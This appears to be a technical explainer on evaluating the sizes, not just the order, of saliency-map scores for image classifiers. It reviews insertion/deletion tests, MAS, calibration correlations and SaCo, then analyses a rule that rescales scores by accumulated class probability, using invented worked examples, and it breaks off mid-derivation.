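# Rescaling saliency scores by accumulated class probability

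## Saliency scores and the probability curve

A saliency map explains one decision by an image classifier. It scores each pixel or region of the image by how much it mattered to the model's output, and is usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. The scores indicate both order (this region mattered more than that one) and size (it mattered three times as much), but the standard tests of saliency maps check only the order. Rescaling by accumulated class probability is an attempt to correct the sizes. The method keeps the order, reveals the regions to the model one after another, records how the probability of the class rises, and uses that record to reset each score.

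Most maps come from gradient, propagation or masking methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use the gradient method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scoring each pixel by the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) use propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passing the output back through the network layer by layer and splitting it up so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) use masking in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, sliding a grey square over the image and recording how far the probability of the correct class drops at each position.

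The maps from these methods and their many descendants differ a good deal. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared the maps that different methods produce for the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The average correlation between maps was 0.48 on one network (ResNet-50) and 0.22 on another (ConvNeXt-tiny). There is no reference map to show which one is correct, and object outlines drawn by people are not a substitute. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) pointed out in *RISE* that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road would then be correct about the classifier but would be marked wrong when compared with the car's outline. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed testing the map on the model itself.

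### The insertion and deletion tests

The idea was a few years old by then. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) treats a heatmap as an ordered list of locations. Its test overwrites small blocks of the image with random pixel values, most relevant block first, and measures how quickly the class score falls. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this into a pair of tests, one that adds regions and one that removes them. The insertion test goes like this:

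1. Sort the regions from the highest score to the lowest. This is the perturbation order.
2. Start from a baseline image, which stands for "nothing revealed yet". For insertion it is a heavily blurred copy of the original. Record the model's probability for the class.
3. Restore the first region in the order to its original pixels, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Carry on until the whole image is back.
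5. Plot the probabilities against the share of the image revealed and take the area under the curve.

Write $P_k$ for the accumulated class probability: the softmax probability of the explained class after the first $k$ regions have come back. (The softmax is the last step of a classifier, which turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one.) With $N$ regions the probability curve is $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_N$. The first value belongs to the baseline image and the last is the model's ordinary prediction on the full picture. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, compute the area as the average height of the curve:

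$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} P_k$$

A large area means the probability rose early, so the regions at the front of the order were enough to recover the class. The deletion test starts from the full image and blanks regions in the same order, so a small area is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues scored 0.727 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, scored 0.677 and 0.123.

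The choice of baseline affects the probability curve. If regions appear on a plain canvas, their edges can influence the classification. For example, an oval patch on grey can look like a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred baseline for insertion because blurring removes most of the detail without creating sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so they set the removed pixels to a constant value instead.

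In both tests, the model has to classify images unlike any in its training data. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) examined a network's internal representations of bird photographs during these tests. With 40% of a photograph masked, its representation was far from those of intact photographs. The representations of blurred images were closer. Nieradzik and colleagues observed that the probability curve fluctuates, and they also attributed this to the unfamiliar images. A small step in the curve may therefore be due as much to the baseline as to the region.

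An area also means little when compared across models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this for text classifiers with two linear toy models, whose weights give the true contribution of each input. Using those contributions as the saliency scores, the paper ran a removal test in which higher is better. One model scored 0.75 and the other 0.90, only because the second relies on fewer inputs.

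Despite this, researchers still use the insertion and deletion tests. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports insertion and deletion areas among its main measures. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on the two tests, smoothing the sorting step so that gradients can pass through it.

### Why the sizes do not count

The procedure uses the scores only in step 1, to sort the regions. If two maps put the regions in the same order, the model receives the same images in the same sequence and returns the same probabilities, so the areas are identical. Edin and colleagues write the area as a function of the model, the input and a permutation, and the scores appear only inside a ranking function. So replacing every score $s_i$ by $g(s_i)$, for any strictly increasing function $g$, does not change the area.

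Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, prove the special case that adding a constant to every score leaves the test result unchanged, and demonstrate it by adding 5% or 10% of the map's maximum to all pixels. They object that the test result doesn't reflect the change in the ratios between scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant is harmless because it preserves those ratios. But adding 1 to scores of 0.9 and 0.1 reduces their ratio from 9:1 to less than 2:1.

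Gomez and colleagues made the same point with pictures. They multiplied the values of a single saliency map by a coefficient and applied a softmax. Increasing the coefficient produced a series of maps in which the highlighted region shrank from a broad patch to a small spot. All the maps have the same areas under the insertion and deletion curves, but a person shown the first and last would form quite different ideas of how much of the bird the classifier needed.

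As a result, few researchers examined the sizes of saliency scores for years. One exception was Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes, it removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the change in the model's output with the sum of the removed scores. Gomez and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the gap when they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet studied the calibration of saliency maps, meaning whether scores are proportional to the regions' effects on the class score. However, Sensitivity-n examines random sets of pixels, not the steps of the probability curve. Measures that compare the scores with the curve itself, such as the alignment penalty of Walker, Simon and colleagues, came later.

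### Taking the sizes from the curve

The insertion test already produces numbers that could serve as sizes. Each step adds one region and changes the probability, so the plainest rule is to give the region that change:

$$a_i = P_i - P_{i-1}$$

This is the region's marginal contribution. Walker, Jha and Ewetz also start from this rule, but apply it to an average of the insertion curve and the flipped deletion curve. Summing the $a_i$ cancels the intermediate probabilities and leaves $P_N - P_0$, the rise in probability from the baseline image to the complete image. For one image whose curve Nieradzik and colleagues plot, the probability rises from zero on a black canvas to about 0.65 with all pixels in place, so the scores would sum to about 0.65.

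That sum doesn't show that the scores are right, because the cancellation works for any order, including a random one. Bach and colleagues had given the same warning about their own method, in which the pixel scores must also add up to the output. Many splits satisfy that condition, including one they construct in which every input gets the same sign as the prediction, which is unrealistic for most problems.

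An example with invented numbers shows what the rule does. An image has five regions, and a saliency method has given them the raw scores in the second column.

| Region | Raw score | $P_k$ once revealed | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (baseline) | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

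The area under this curve is 3.96/6, or 0.66, and it would still be 0.66 if the raw scores were 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The actual raw scores are rather flat. Region 1 has 30% of the total score but adds half of the probability, while regions 4 and 5 together have 20% of the score but add a tenth of the probability.

The marginal contributions match the curve exactly, by construction, but they no longer match the order used to compute them. Region 3 gets 0.32 and overtakes region 2, which gets 0.08. Region 2 is now tied with region 4, which had half its raw score. In a smaller example from Walker, Jha and Ewetz, three patches with the curve 0, 3, 3, 4 receive scores of 3, 0 and 1, so the third patch moves ahead of the second.

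The new order isn't reliable, because the differences behind it depend on the old order. Region 3 added 0.32 when region 2 was already visible, and nobody has run the model on regions 1 and 3 alone. Re-sorting the regions would produce a new sequence of images, a new curve and new differences, which may contradict the new order too.

One of the toy models in Edin and colleagues shows the problem. It outputs 0.7 if inputs 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if inputs 3 and 4 are both present. When the inputs are revealed in numerical order, the output is 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0, so the difference rule gives input 1 no credit and input 2 the full 0.7. Revealing input 2 before input 1 reverses their credit, even though the two play the same role in the model. A late jump in the curve can therefore mean either that the saliency method ranked a region too low or that the region completes something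 an earlier region began, and the curve alone is not enough to determine which.

The differences can also be negative, since the probability doesn't have to rise at every step, though some evidence suggests it usually does. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reports that in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, revealing a larger area never lowered the model's confidence, up to the area at which it matched the confidence on the full image. But those masks were optimised to keep the confidence as high as possible at each size, so the result may not hold for regions revealed in the order of an ordinary saliency map. Evaluation code often removes the drops in probability. For instance, the scoring procedure in *FRInGe* (2026) replaces the insertion curve with its running maximum. The difference rule would then give a region that lowered the probability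 a score of zero instead of a negative one.

### What rescaling has to satisfy

Rescaling, in the strict sense, changes the sizes of the scores but keeps their order. It aims to keep what is useful in the difference rule without its reversals. Scores must fall along the perturbation order, and they must shrink as the class becomes certain, because little is left to gain near a probability of 1 (saturation). The raw scores in the example meet the first requirement but do poorly on the second, since region 4 still scores 0.4 when the probability is already 0.90. The marginal contributions shrink towards the end, but they violate the first requirement at region 3.

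The two conflict whenever the curve has a late jump. For the sizes to fall along the order and also add up step by step to a curve, each step of the curve must be smaller than the one before, which is the condition Walker, Jha and Ewetz impose. The curve in the example violates it, since a step of 0.08 comes before one of 0.32. So any method that keeps this order must give region 2 more than the model's response supports, or region 3 less, or both.

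The second demand also depends on the choice of units. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before the softmax, noting that a class can gain probability merely because the scores of other classes fall. Gevaert and colleagues also treat the raw scores as the model's output. The choice of units changes which regions look important. In the example, regions 2 and 4 each add 0.08 to the class probability. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for the class divided by the probability against it), region 2 adds about 0.32 and region 4 adds about 1.69, about five times as much.

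## Measures that compare score size with probability change

By 2024, researchers had proposed three measures that use the sizes of saliency scores as well as their order. All three compare the scores with changes in the model's output, but they obtain those changes from different experiments. A map that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) comes from the 2024 paper in which Walker and colleagues objected that the insertion test ignores a constant added to every score. They want each score to be directly proportional to the change its region causes in the output, a property they call proportional sensitivity. MAS checks for it with two curves. The model response $MR_k$ is the accumulated class probability $P_k$, stretched so that it runs from 0 to 1. The density response is the share of the total score revealed so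 far:

$$DR_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i|}$$

If every score were proportional to its step in the probability curve, the two curves would coincide. The alignment penalty is the gap between them, $AP_k = |MR_k - DR_k|$, and the insertion score is the average model response minus the average penalty:

$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \overline{MR} - \overline{AP}$$

In the deletion version, both curves fall from 1 to 0 and a smaller area is better, so the penalty is added. Walker and colleagues also recommend reporting the insertion score minus the deletion score, because a map can score well on one and badly on the other.

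The earlier invented five-region image has the curve 0, 0.50, 0.58, 0.90, 0.98, 1.00. The insertion test gave the same area, 0.66, to a flat map (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2) and a peaked one (0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01).

| Regions revealed | $P_k$ | Flat map: share of score | Penalty | Peaked map: share of score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
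| 2 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average penalty is 0.06 for the flat map and 0.14 for the peaked one, so their MAS insertion scores are 0.60 and 0.52. Because the penalty is never negative, a map's MAS insertion score for a given order cannot exceed the area under the model response curve. A map reaches that limit only if its scores are proportional to the steps of the curve. Metric-Driven Attributions, a later method by Walker, Jha and Ewetz, therefore fits its scores to the curve, so a high MAS is weak evidence that those scores are faithful.

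The main example in the 2024 paper is a photograph of a warplane with two gradient-based maps. Left integrated gradients averages gradients over the early part of a series of blends between an empty image and the real one. Guided backpropagation computes a single gradient but removes negative parts as it passes back through the network. Left integrated gradients ranks higher when only the order of the scores counts, with a model response of 0.992 against 0.975. But its map has faint scores scattered over the background, and its alignment penalty is 0.183 against 0.067. Subtracting the penalties gives final scores of 0.992 − 0.183 = 0.809 for left integrated gradients and 0.975 − 0.067 = 0.908 for guided backpropagation, which reverses the ranking.

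Walker and colleagues' case for the reversal is less secure than it sounds. They present it as the right answer because the two maps look nearly identical apart from the noise. But an area of 0.992 means the probability was close to its final value almost from the first step. The ideal map for such a curve puts nearly all of its score on the first few pixels, so the penalty mostly measures how spread out the map is. The background pixels may well be irrelevant to the model, but the curve can't show this, because even a relevant pixel could not have moved the probability much after saturation.

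However, more concentrated maps don't always score higher. *FRInGe*, which introduces a gradient-based explanation method, compares several variants of it on ResNet-18. A variant without spatial smoothing gave more concentrated maps than the full method (0.785 against 0.706 on an index where 1 is the most concentrated), but its MAS insertion score was lower (0.399 against 0.597). Its plain insertion area was also lower, so much of the gap in MAS score probably came from a worse insertion order.

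### How well the evidence for it holds up

Walker and colleagues compared MAS with the insertion and deletion tests and two related insertion measures. They used photographs from ImageNet and aerial scenes from RESISC45, with one convolutional network and one vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches).

The sensitivity test altered maps for 1,000 images from each collection by adding either a constant of 5% to 50% of the map's maximum or a little random noise. Sensitivity is the distance between the old and new curves, relative to the original area. Under a constant offset, the older measures necessarily scored exactly zero, while MAS scored between 20% and 28%. With noise, MAS's advantage varied a lot. It scored 14.65 against 14.17 for the insertion test on ImageNet with the convolutional network, but 11.60 against 1.51 on the aerial scenes.

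This test favors any change in the result, whether an increase or a decrease. Adding 0.1 to every score of the peaked map above raises its MAS from 0.52 to 0.58, because the original map was too concentrated. In the paper's experiments, MAS fell for the altered maps, which suggests those maps were too diffuse before they were altered, but the formula does not guarantee a decrease.

The paper tests each measure's consistency by checking whether it ranks the same three explanation methods in the same order on each of 5,000 images. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that equals 1 for identical rankings. On ImageNet with the convolutional network, MAS deletion reached 0.678, compared with 0.378 for the ordinary deletion test, and MAS insertion reached 0.634, compared with 0.479. On the aerial scenes, the insertion scores were 0.158 and 0.015, so MAS was better but still very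 inconsistent. The paper uses methods whose maps look very different because no measure could be expected to rank similar ones consistently. A measure that reliably gives low scores to noisy-looking maps would do well in this test, whether or not the noise misrepresents the model.

The last test replaced the baseline image with random values or the dataset's mean colour, and checked how closely each measure's ranking still matched its original one. MAS stayed closer to its original ranking than the older tests did in all 24 comparisons. Some advantage was expected, because the density response depends only on the scores and so doesn't change with the baseline. Agreement was still modest, reaching at most 0.680 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was about 0.16 for insertion on the aerial scenes with the convolutional network.

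*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives more reason to worry about the baseline. It compares four ways of removing a patch in the deletion test, using a breast MRI classifier. When patches were blacked out, the six explanation methods in this comparison got between 0.346 and 0.358, and random scores got 0.355. When the transformer's attention to the removed patches was blocked instead, the methods got between 0.336 and 0.417, and random scores got 0.512. The best method also changed with the type of removal. The paper doesn't test MAS, but the model response in MAS is the same kind of curve, so it has the same problem.

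MAS is still in use, mostly as a supplement. *FRInGe* reports it as "attribution calibration", alongside the ordinary area scores. On Inception-v3, the paper's new method scores higher than an older one, BlurIG, on MAS insertion (0.761 to 0.735) but lower on plain insertion (0.709 to 0.758). The two tests start from differently blurred images, so these scores don't show whether BlurIG has the better order and the new method the better sizes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a reporting checklist, notes that the top method on one faithfulness measure is often at the bottom on another, and advises against treating any single measure as authoritative.

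### Correlating each score with its step

Two years before MAS, Gomez and colleagues had given a definition of what the sizes should be. They call a saliency map perfectly calibrated if, for any two regions, the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the regions' impacts $v$ on the class score:

$$\frac{s_i}{s_j} = \frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

A region with twice the score should matter twice as much. To measure this, they run the deletion test and record the drop in the class score at each step. Deletion Correlation is the ordinary linear (Pearson) correlation between those drops and the scores of the regions masked. Insertion Correlation does the same for the rises as regions return to a blurred image:

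$$IC = \text{corr}\left(s_k,\; P_k - P_{k-1}\right)$$

So it correlates the saliency scores with the marginal contributions.

On the five-region image, the Insertion Correlation is 0.73 for the flat map and 0.83 for the peaked map, whereas MAS ranks the flat map higher. The correlation treats each step separately, so the peaked map benefits from having its one large score at the step with the one large probability change. MAS uses running totals and penalises the peaked map because 90% of its score has accumulated when the probability is only 0.50.

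Correlation is also a loose test of the definition. If each score is the marginal contribution plus 1, the correlation is still perfect, but the ratio between the first and last regions' scores falls from 25:1 (0.50 to 0.02) to about 1.5:1. MAS was designed to detect this same constant offset.

Gomez and colleagues computed both measures on a bird-recognition dataset. For six saliency methods applied to ResNet-50, Deletion Correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.57, and the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues scored highest. Insertion Correlation ranged from −0.12 to −0.04, about what random scores would give. They took this as a sign that nobody had designed saliency methods for calibration, not that the methods were bad.

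The plain insertion areas in the same benchmark suggest a more specific reason. They are between 0.16 and 0.27 for these six, which means the class score stayed low for most of the test and rose late, when only regions with small scores were left to insert. Telling one bird species from another probably takes fine detail that a blurred picture lacks. If so, rescaling has a problem here too, because scores that decrease along the order can't follow a curve whose largest steps come at the end, whatever their sizes.

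The two correlations have had some use since, for instance as faithfulness measures in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (2022). More recent evaluations often keep the correlation but drop the cumulative order:

- Faithfulness correlation, like Sensitivity-n, tests the summed scores of random sets of a fixed size. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalises it as one criterion among several. *VARSHAP* (2025) runs it with 100 random sets of six features.
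- Faithfulness estimation removes one feature at a time from the intact input. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, correlates each feature's score with the resulting change in output.

Neither uses the probability curve, so either could serve as a separate check on scores derived from it.

### Removing groups one at a time

The third measure makes a similar break with the cumulative curve. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), Wu, Kang and colleagues propose the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which works like this:

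1. Sort the pixels by score and cut them into $K$ groups of equal size, typically ten. Add up the scores in each group to get $s(G_i)$.
2. Replace the pixels of one group with the image's mean value, leave everything else intact, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Restore the group and repeat for the next.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score caused at least as large a fall, the pair counts in the map's favour, with a weight $w_{ij}$ equal to the difference between the two scores. Otherwise the same difference counts against it, as a negative weight.
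4. Divide the sum of the weights by the sum of their absolute values:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and random scores should get about 0.

Wu and colleagues use a picture of an elephant to explain the separate removals. A cumulative test removes the sky (lowest scores) only after the elephant (highest scores), so it never measures what the sky contributes to an otherwise intact picture. In another example, a photograph of a linnet, the model had lost more than 0.9 of its confidence once the top 30% of pixels were gone, and removing more made almost no difference. This happened with all three maps they tried, including a random one.

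Separate removals matter for scores fitted to a cumulative curve because they provide new observations. In the toy model of Edin and colleagues, inputs 1 and 2 count only as a pair, as do inputs 3 and 4. The marginal contributions of 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.3 match the cumulative curve perfectly, but removing each input on its own from the complete set lowers the output by 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. SaCo penalizes one pair, because input 4 has a higher score than input 1 but less than half its effect, and the coefficient is therefore 0.75 instead of 1. It would be lower still if ties counted against the map, since inputs 1 and 2 have equal effects but very unequal scores.

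Removing regions separately can also mislead. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either of two dogs in an image. Removing either one alone does not change the class probability, so both seem irrelevant. Starting from an empty image and adding regions would show that the first dog added matters. A fitted score that disagrees with SaCo may therefore be wrong, or it may reflect redundancy that SaCo does not detect.

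SaCo is also a weaker test of score sizes than its description suggests. It uses the differences between scores, but it uses the model only to determine which of two groups had the larger effect. If every pair is in the right order, the coefficient is 1 whatever the sizes of the scores. Rescaling keeps the groups and their effects unchanged, so it can improve the coefficient only by shrinking the score differences in the wrongly ordered pairs relative to the rest. Adding a constant to every pixel's score doesn't change the coefficient, because the constant cancels in each difference, so MAS is the only one of the three measures that detects a constant offset. Wu and colleagues considered using ratios instead of differences but rejected them, because many methods scale their maps to run from 0 to 1 and dividing by a score near zero gives a very large ratio.

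In experiments with ten explanation methods and three vision transformers, SaCo gave random scores a value near zero on all three datasets, while cumulative measures sometimes ranked random scores above established methods. SaCo's rankings of individual images correlated only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older measures, which correlated 0.48 on average with each other. This shows that SaCo measures something different, but it doesn't show that SaCo measures faithfulness better. SaCo's results also depend on the number of groups. On ImageNet, Transformer Attribution scores higher than ATTCAT with five groups (0.568 against 0.318) but lower with twenty (0.291 against 0.362).

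*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies SaCo to a model that estimates a person's pulse from video, rather than to a classifier. The model outputs a waveform, so the study measures how much the predicted waveform changes when a group of pixels is replaced with the clip's average colour. The paper argues that this replacement keeps the input within the training distribution. That seems optimistic, because the network that Gomez and colleagues examined represented masked bird photographs very differently from intact ones.

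### Two meanings of monotonicity

Papers on saliency maps use "monotonicity" in at least two senses. In one sense, it requires the model's output to keep rising as regions are added. *DocXEval* computes a measure of this kind by starting from a baseline input and adding groups of features from the lowest score to the highest.

In the second sense, monotonicity means that regions with higher scores should have larger effects. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, treat a feature as important to the extent that predictions get worse when its value is unknown. They hold all other features fixed, let feature $i$ vary over its possible values, and compute the expected loss $e_i$, which is the average error relative to the original prediction. They define monotonicity as the Spearman rank correlation between the absolute scores $|s_i|$ and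 the losses $e_i$. This measure needs no baseline image. On a test function with a known formula, plain gradients reached 0.99, integrated gradients 0.59 and random scores 0.12.

If every region raises the probability but the scores are in the wrong order, the curve still rises but the rank correlation is poor. *DocXEval* reports both measures and calls the rank correlation Monotonicity Correlation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a similar measure, correlating the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the output changes when features are perturbed one at a time.

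Neither sense of monotonicity tests the sizes of scores. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ask for scores *proportional* to the expected loss, but a rank correlation can't check this because any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. A third usage, in the explanation benchmark *BEExAI* (2024), is closer to what rescaling needs. There, a perfect monotonicity of 1 means that each feature brings a larger marginal improvement than any less important one, so the steps on an insertion curve get smaller as features are added in order of importance.

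MAS assumes monotonicity in the first sense instead of testing for it. The density response can never fall, so a dip in the probability would penalize every map. Walker and colleagues therefore force the model response to be monotone before comparing it with the density response. *FRInGe* uses the running maximum to do this.

Taking the running maximum hides regions that lower the probability. Suppose the curve is 0, 0.60, 0.90, 0.50, 0.97, 1.00, so that the third region lowers the class probability by 0.40, perhaps because it shows a competing object. A map gives the five regions scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Its average penalty against the actual curve is about 0.08, nearly all of it from the third region. The running maximum changes the curve to 0, 0.60, 0.90, 0.90, 0.97, 1.00, and the penalty drops to 0.01. The map is therefore barely penalized for scoring evidence against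 the class as weak evidence for it. A map that gave the region a negative score would not benefit from the sign, because the density response uses absolute values.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises maps for the insertion and deletion areas, concedes that monotonicity is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, but argues that anyone who publishes a single ranked map has already assumed it. Without monotonicity, the best regions to show could differ for every number of regions, so each number would need its own map.

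The forced curve can also change the reported numbers. MAS subtracts a penalty, so it should never exceed the area it starts from. In *FRInGe*, however, the method's MAS insertion score on ResNet-18 is 0.597, while its plain insertion area is 0.492. The excess must come from the running maximum, the different blur, or the images that the MAS evaluation leaves out because blurring didn't lower the model's confidence, but the paper doesn't separate these effects.

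## Scaling each score by the probability still to be gained

The simplest way to tie score sizes to the probability curve is to shrink each score according to how certain the model already was when the region appeared. Write $r_i$ for the raw score of the $i$-th region in the perturbation order. Just before that region appears, the class probability is $P_{i-1}$, so at most $1-P_{i-1}$ is left to gain. The rule multiplies the two:

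$$s_i = r_i\,(1 - P_{i-1})$$

A region that appears when the probability is 0.20 keeps 80% of its raw score. One that appears at 0.98 keeps 2%.

This rule illustrates the idea, and no published method appears to have exactly this form. The closest is probably the method in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019). It passes relevance back from the output to the pixels, starting with $P_N(1-P_N)$ for the explained class and negative values that sum to $-P_N(1-P_N)$ for the other classes. But $P_N$ is the probability on the complete image, so a more confident prediction shrinks every score in the map by the same proportion. Dividing the map by its largest value for display cancels this change.

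Two other methods compute scores from the changes along an order, without the factor $1-P_{i-1}$. *Less is More* (2025) uses the marginal effects of regions it has already ranked. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds up the output changes on the way from a baseline image to the real one. It looks for the order that makes the scores most unequal, preferring (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). This choice of order concentrates its maps without shrinking the later scores.

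### Why the scores fall steadily

The proof needs three conditions: the raw scores are non-negative, they run from highest to lowest, and the probability never falls. Then

$$r_i(1-P_{i-1}) \;\ge\; r_{i+1}(1-P_{i-1}) \;\ge\; r_{i+1}(1-P_i)$$

The first step holds because $r_i \ge r_{i+1}$ and $1-P_{i-1}$ is not negative. The second holds because $P_i \ge P_{i-1}$ and $r_{i+1}$ is not negative. The left end is $s_i$ and the right end is $s_{i+1}$, so the new scores never rise along the order. In general, the product of two non-negative, non-increasing sequences is non-increasing.

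The argument fails for negative scores. If two regions have raw scores of −0.1 and −0.2 and their factors are 0.5 and 0.1, the new scores are −0.05 and −0.02, which reverses their order. The rule also creates ties if the probability reaches exactly 1, because every later score becomes zero.

A dip in the curve can also reverse the order. With the curve from the discussion of monotonicity (0, 0.60, 0.90, 0.50, 0.97, 1.00) and raw scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the rule gives 0.60, 0.12, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.0006. The fourth region now scores higher than the third because the third region lowered the probability, which left more to gain.

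The running maximum of the curve repairs this:

$$M_i = \max(P_0, P_1, \dots, P_i)$$

$M_i$ never decreases and never exceeds 1, so the proof still holds with $M$ in place of $P$. In the example, this change lowers the fourth region's factor from 0.50 to 0.10 and its score from 0.015 to 0.003, again below the third region's 0.005.

As in Magnitude Aligned Scoring, the running maximum hides the third region's negative effect. Here it also hides most of the fourth region's positive effect. That region raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.97, the second-largest rise on the curve, but its score is half a percent of the first region's. The running maximum was still 0.90 when the model's probability was 0.50, and readers can't tell this from the final map without the original curve.

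### The five-region example

The invented five-region image from earlier has no dips, so it needs no repair. The second-to-last column gives each region's share of the total after rescaling. These shares can be compared with the regions' marginal contributions because the contributions also sum to 1.

| Region | Raw score | Factor $1-P_{i-1}$ | New score | Share of new total | Marginal contribution |
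|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.294 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The new scores fall steadily to nearly zero, as intended, but they are not proportional to the marginal contributions. Region 2's score is three times its contribution, and region 3's is a little over half its contribution.

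Rescaling improves the Insertion Correlation from 0.73 to 0.86. But the average alignment penalty stays at about 0.06, because the rule corrects the share of region 1 and then gives too much to region 2.

The mismatch arises because a region's score depends on the probability before the region appeared, not on how much the region changed it. Region 3 raised the probability from 0.58 to 0.90, but it would have received the same score of 0.294 if it had changed nothing. The increase affects only the scores of regions 4 and 5.

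There is one case in which the rule reproduces the marginal contributions exactly. Setting $r_i(1-P_{i-1})$ equal to $P_i-P_{i-1}$ and solving for the raw score gives

$$r_i = \frac{P_i - P_{i-1}}{1 - P_{i-1}}$$

For the rule to work, each region's raw score would have to equal the fraction of the remaining gap that the region closes. In the example, these fractions are 0.50, 0.16, 0.76, 0.80 and 1.00. They mostly rise from one region to the next, while the raw scores fall. Saliency methods aren't designed to measure this fraction, so there is little reason to expect the rule to work in general.

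The rule can also make a map worse. Its factors never increase along the order, so it can only move score towards the front. This helps if the raw map is too flat, but the peaked map from earlier already gives region 1 too much score. The rule raises that region's share from 90% to 96%, and the average alignment penalty increases from 0.14 to 0.16.

### Where the levelling-off comes from

The rule assumes that a region matters less if it appears when the class is nearly certain. Later regions may contribute less, for instance because they repeat earlier evidence, and whether they do is partly an empirical question. But a probability curve levels off even when every region contributes the same amount.

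In a two-class example, an image has five regions, each of which adds 2 to the log-odds of one class. The baseline image has log-odds of −4 and the complete image has 6. The softmax turns log-odds $L$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$.

| Regions revealed | Log-odds | Probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | – | – |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
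| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each step adds the same amount of evidence, but the gains in probability differ by a factor of more than 20. The regions are interchangeable, so every order produces the same curve. Neither the order nor redundancy between regions can explain the curve's shape, so saturation is partly a property of the softmax.

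Zhang and colleagues instead expect that a random order tends to change the output linearly. Their derivation assumes that a step has the same expected size wherever it falls in the sequence. That assumption is false here, because a probability can't go above 1, so the steps have to shrink as it gets close to 1.

Suppose a saliency method describes this model correctly, giving all five regions a raw score of 1. The rule changes the scores to 0.98, 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02. The first region now scores about 55 times as high as the last, and which region comes first depends only on how the software breaks ties. If the scores are supposed to measure evidence, the rule makes a correct map wrong.

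What the factor does measure is clearer from two derivatives. When the log-odds rise slightly, the probability and its logarithm rise at the rates

$$\frac{dp}{dL} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ln p}{dL} = 1-p$$

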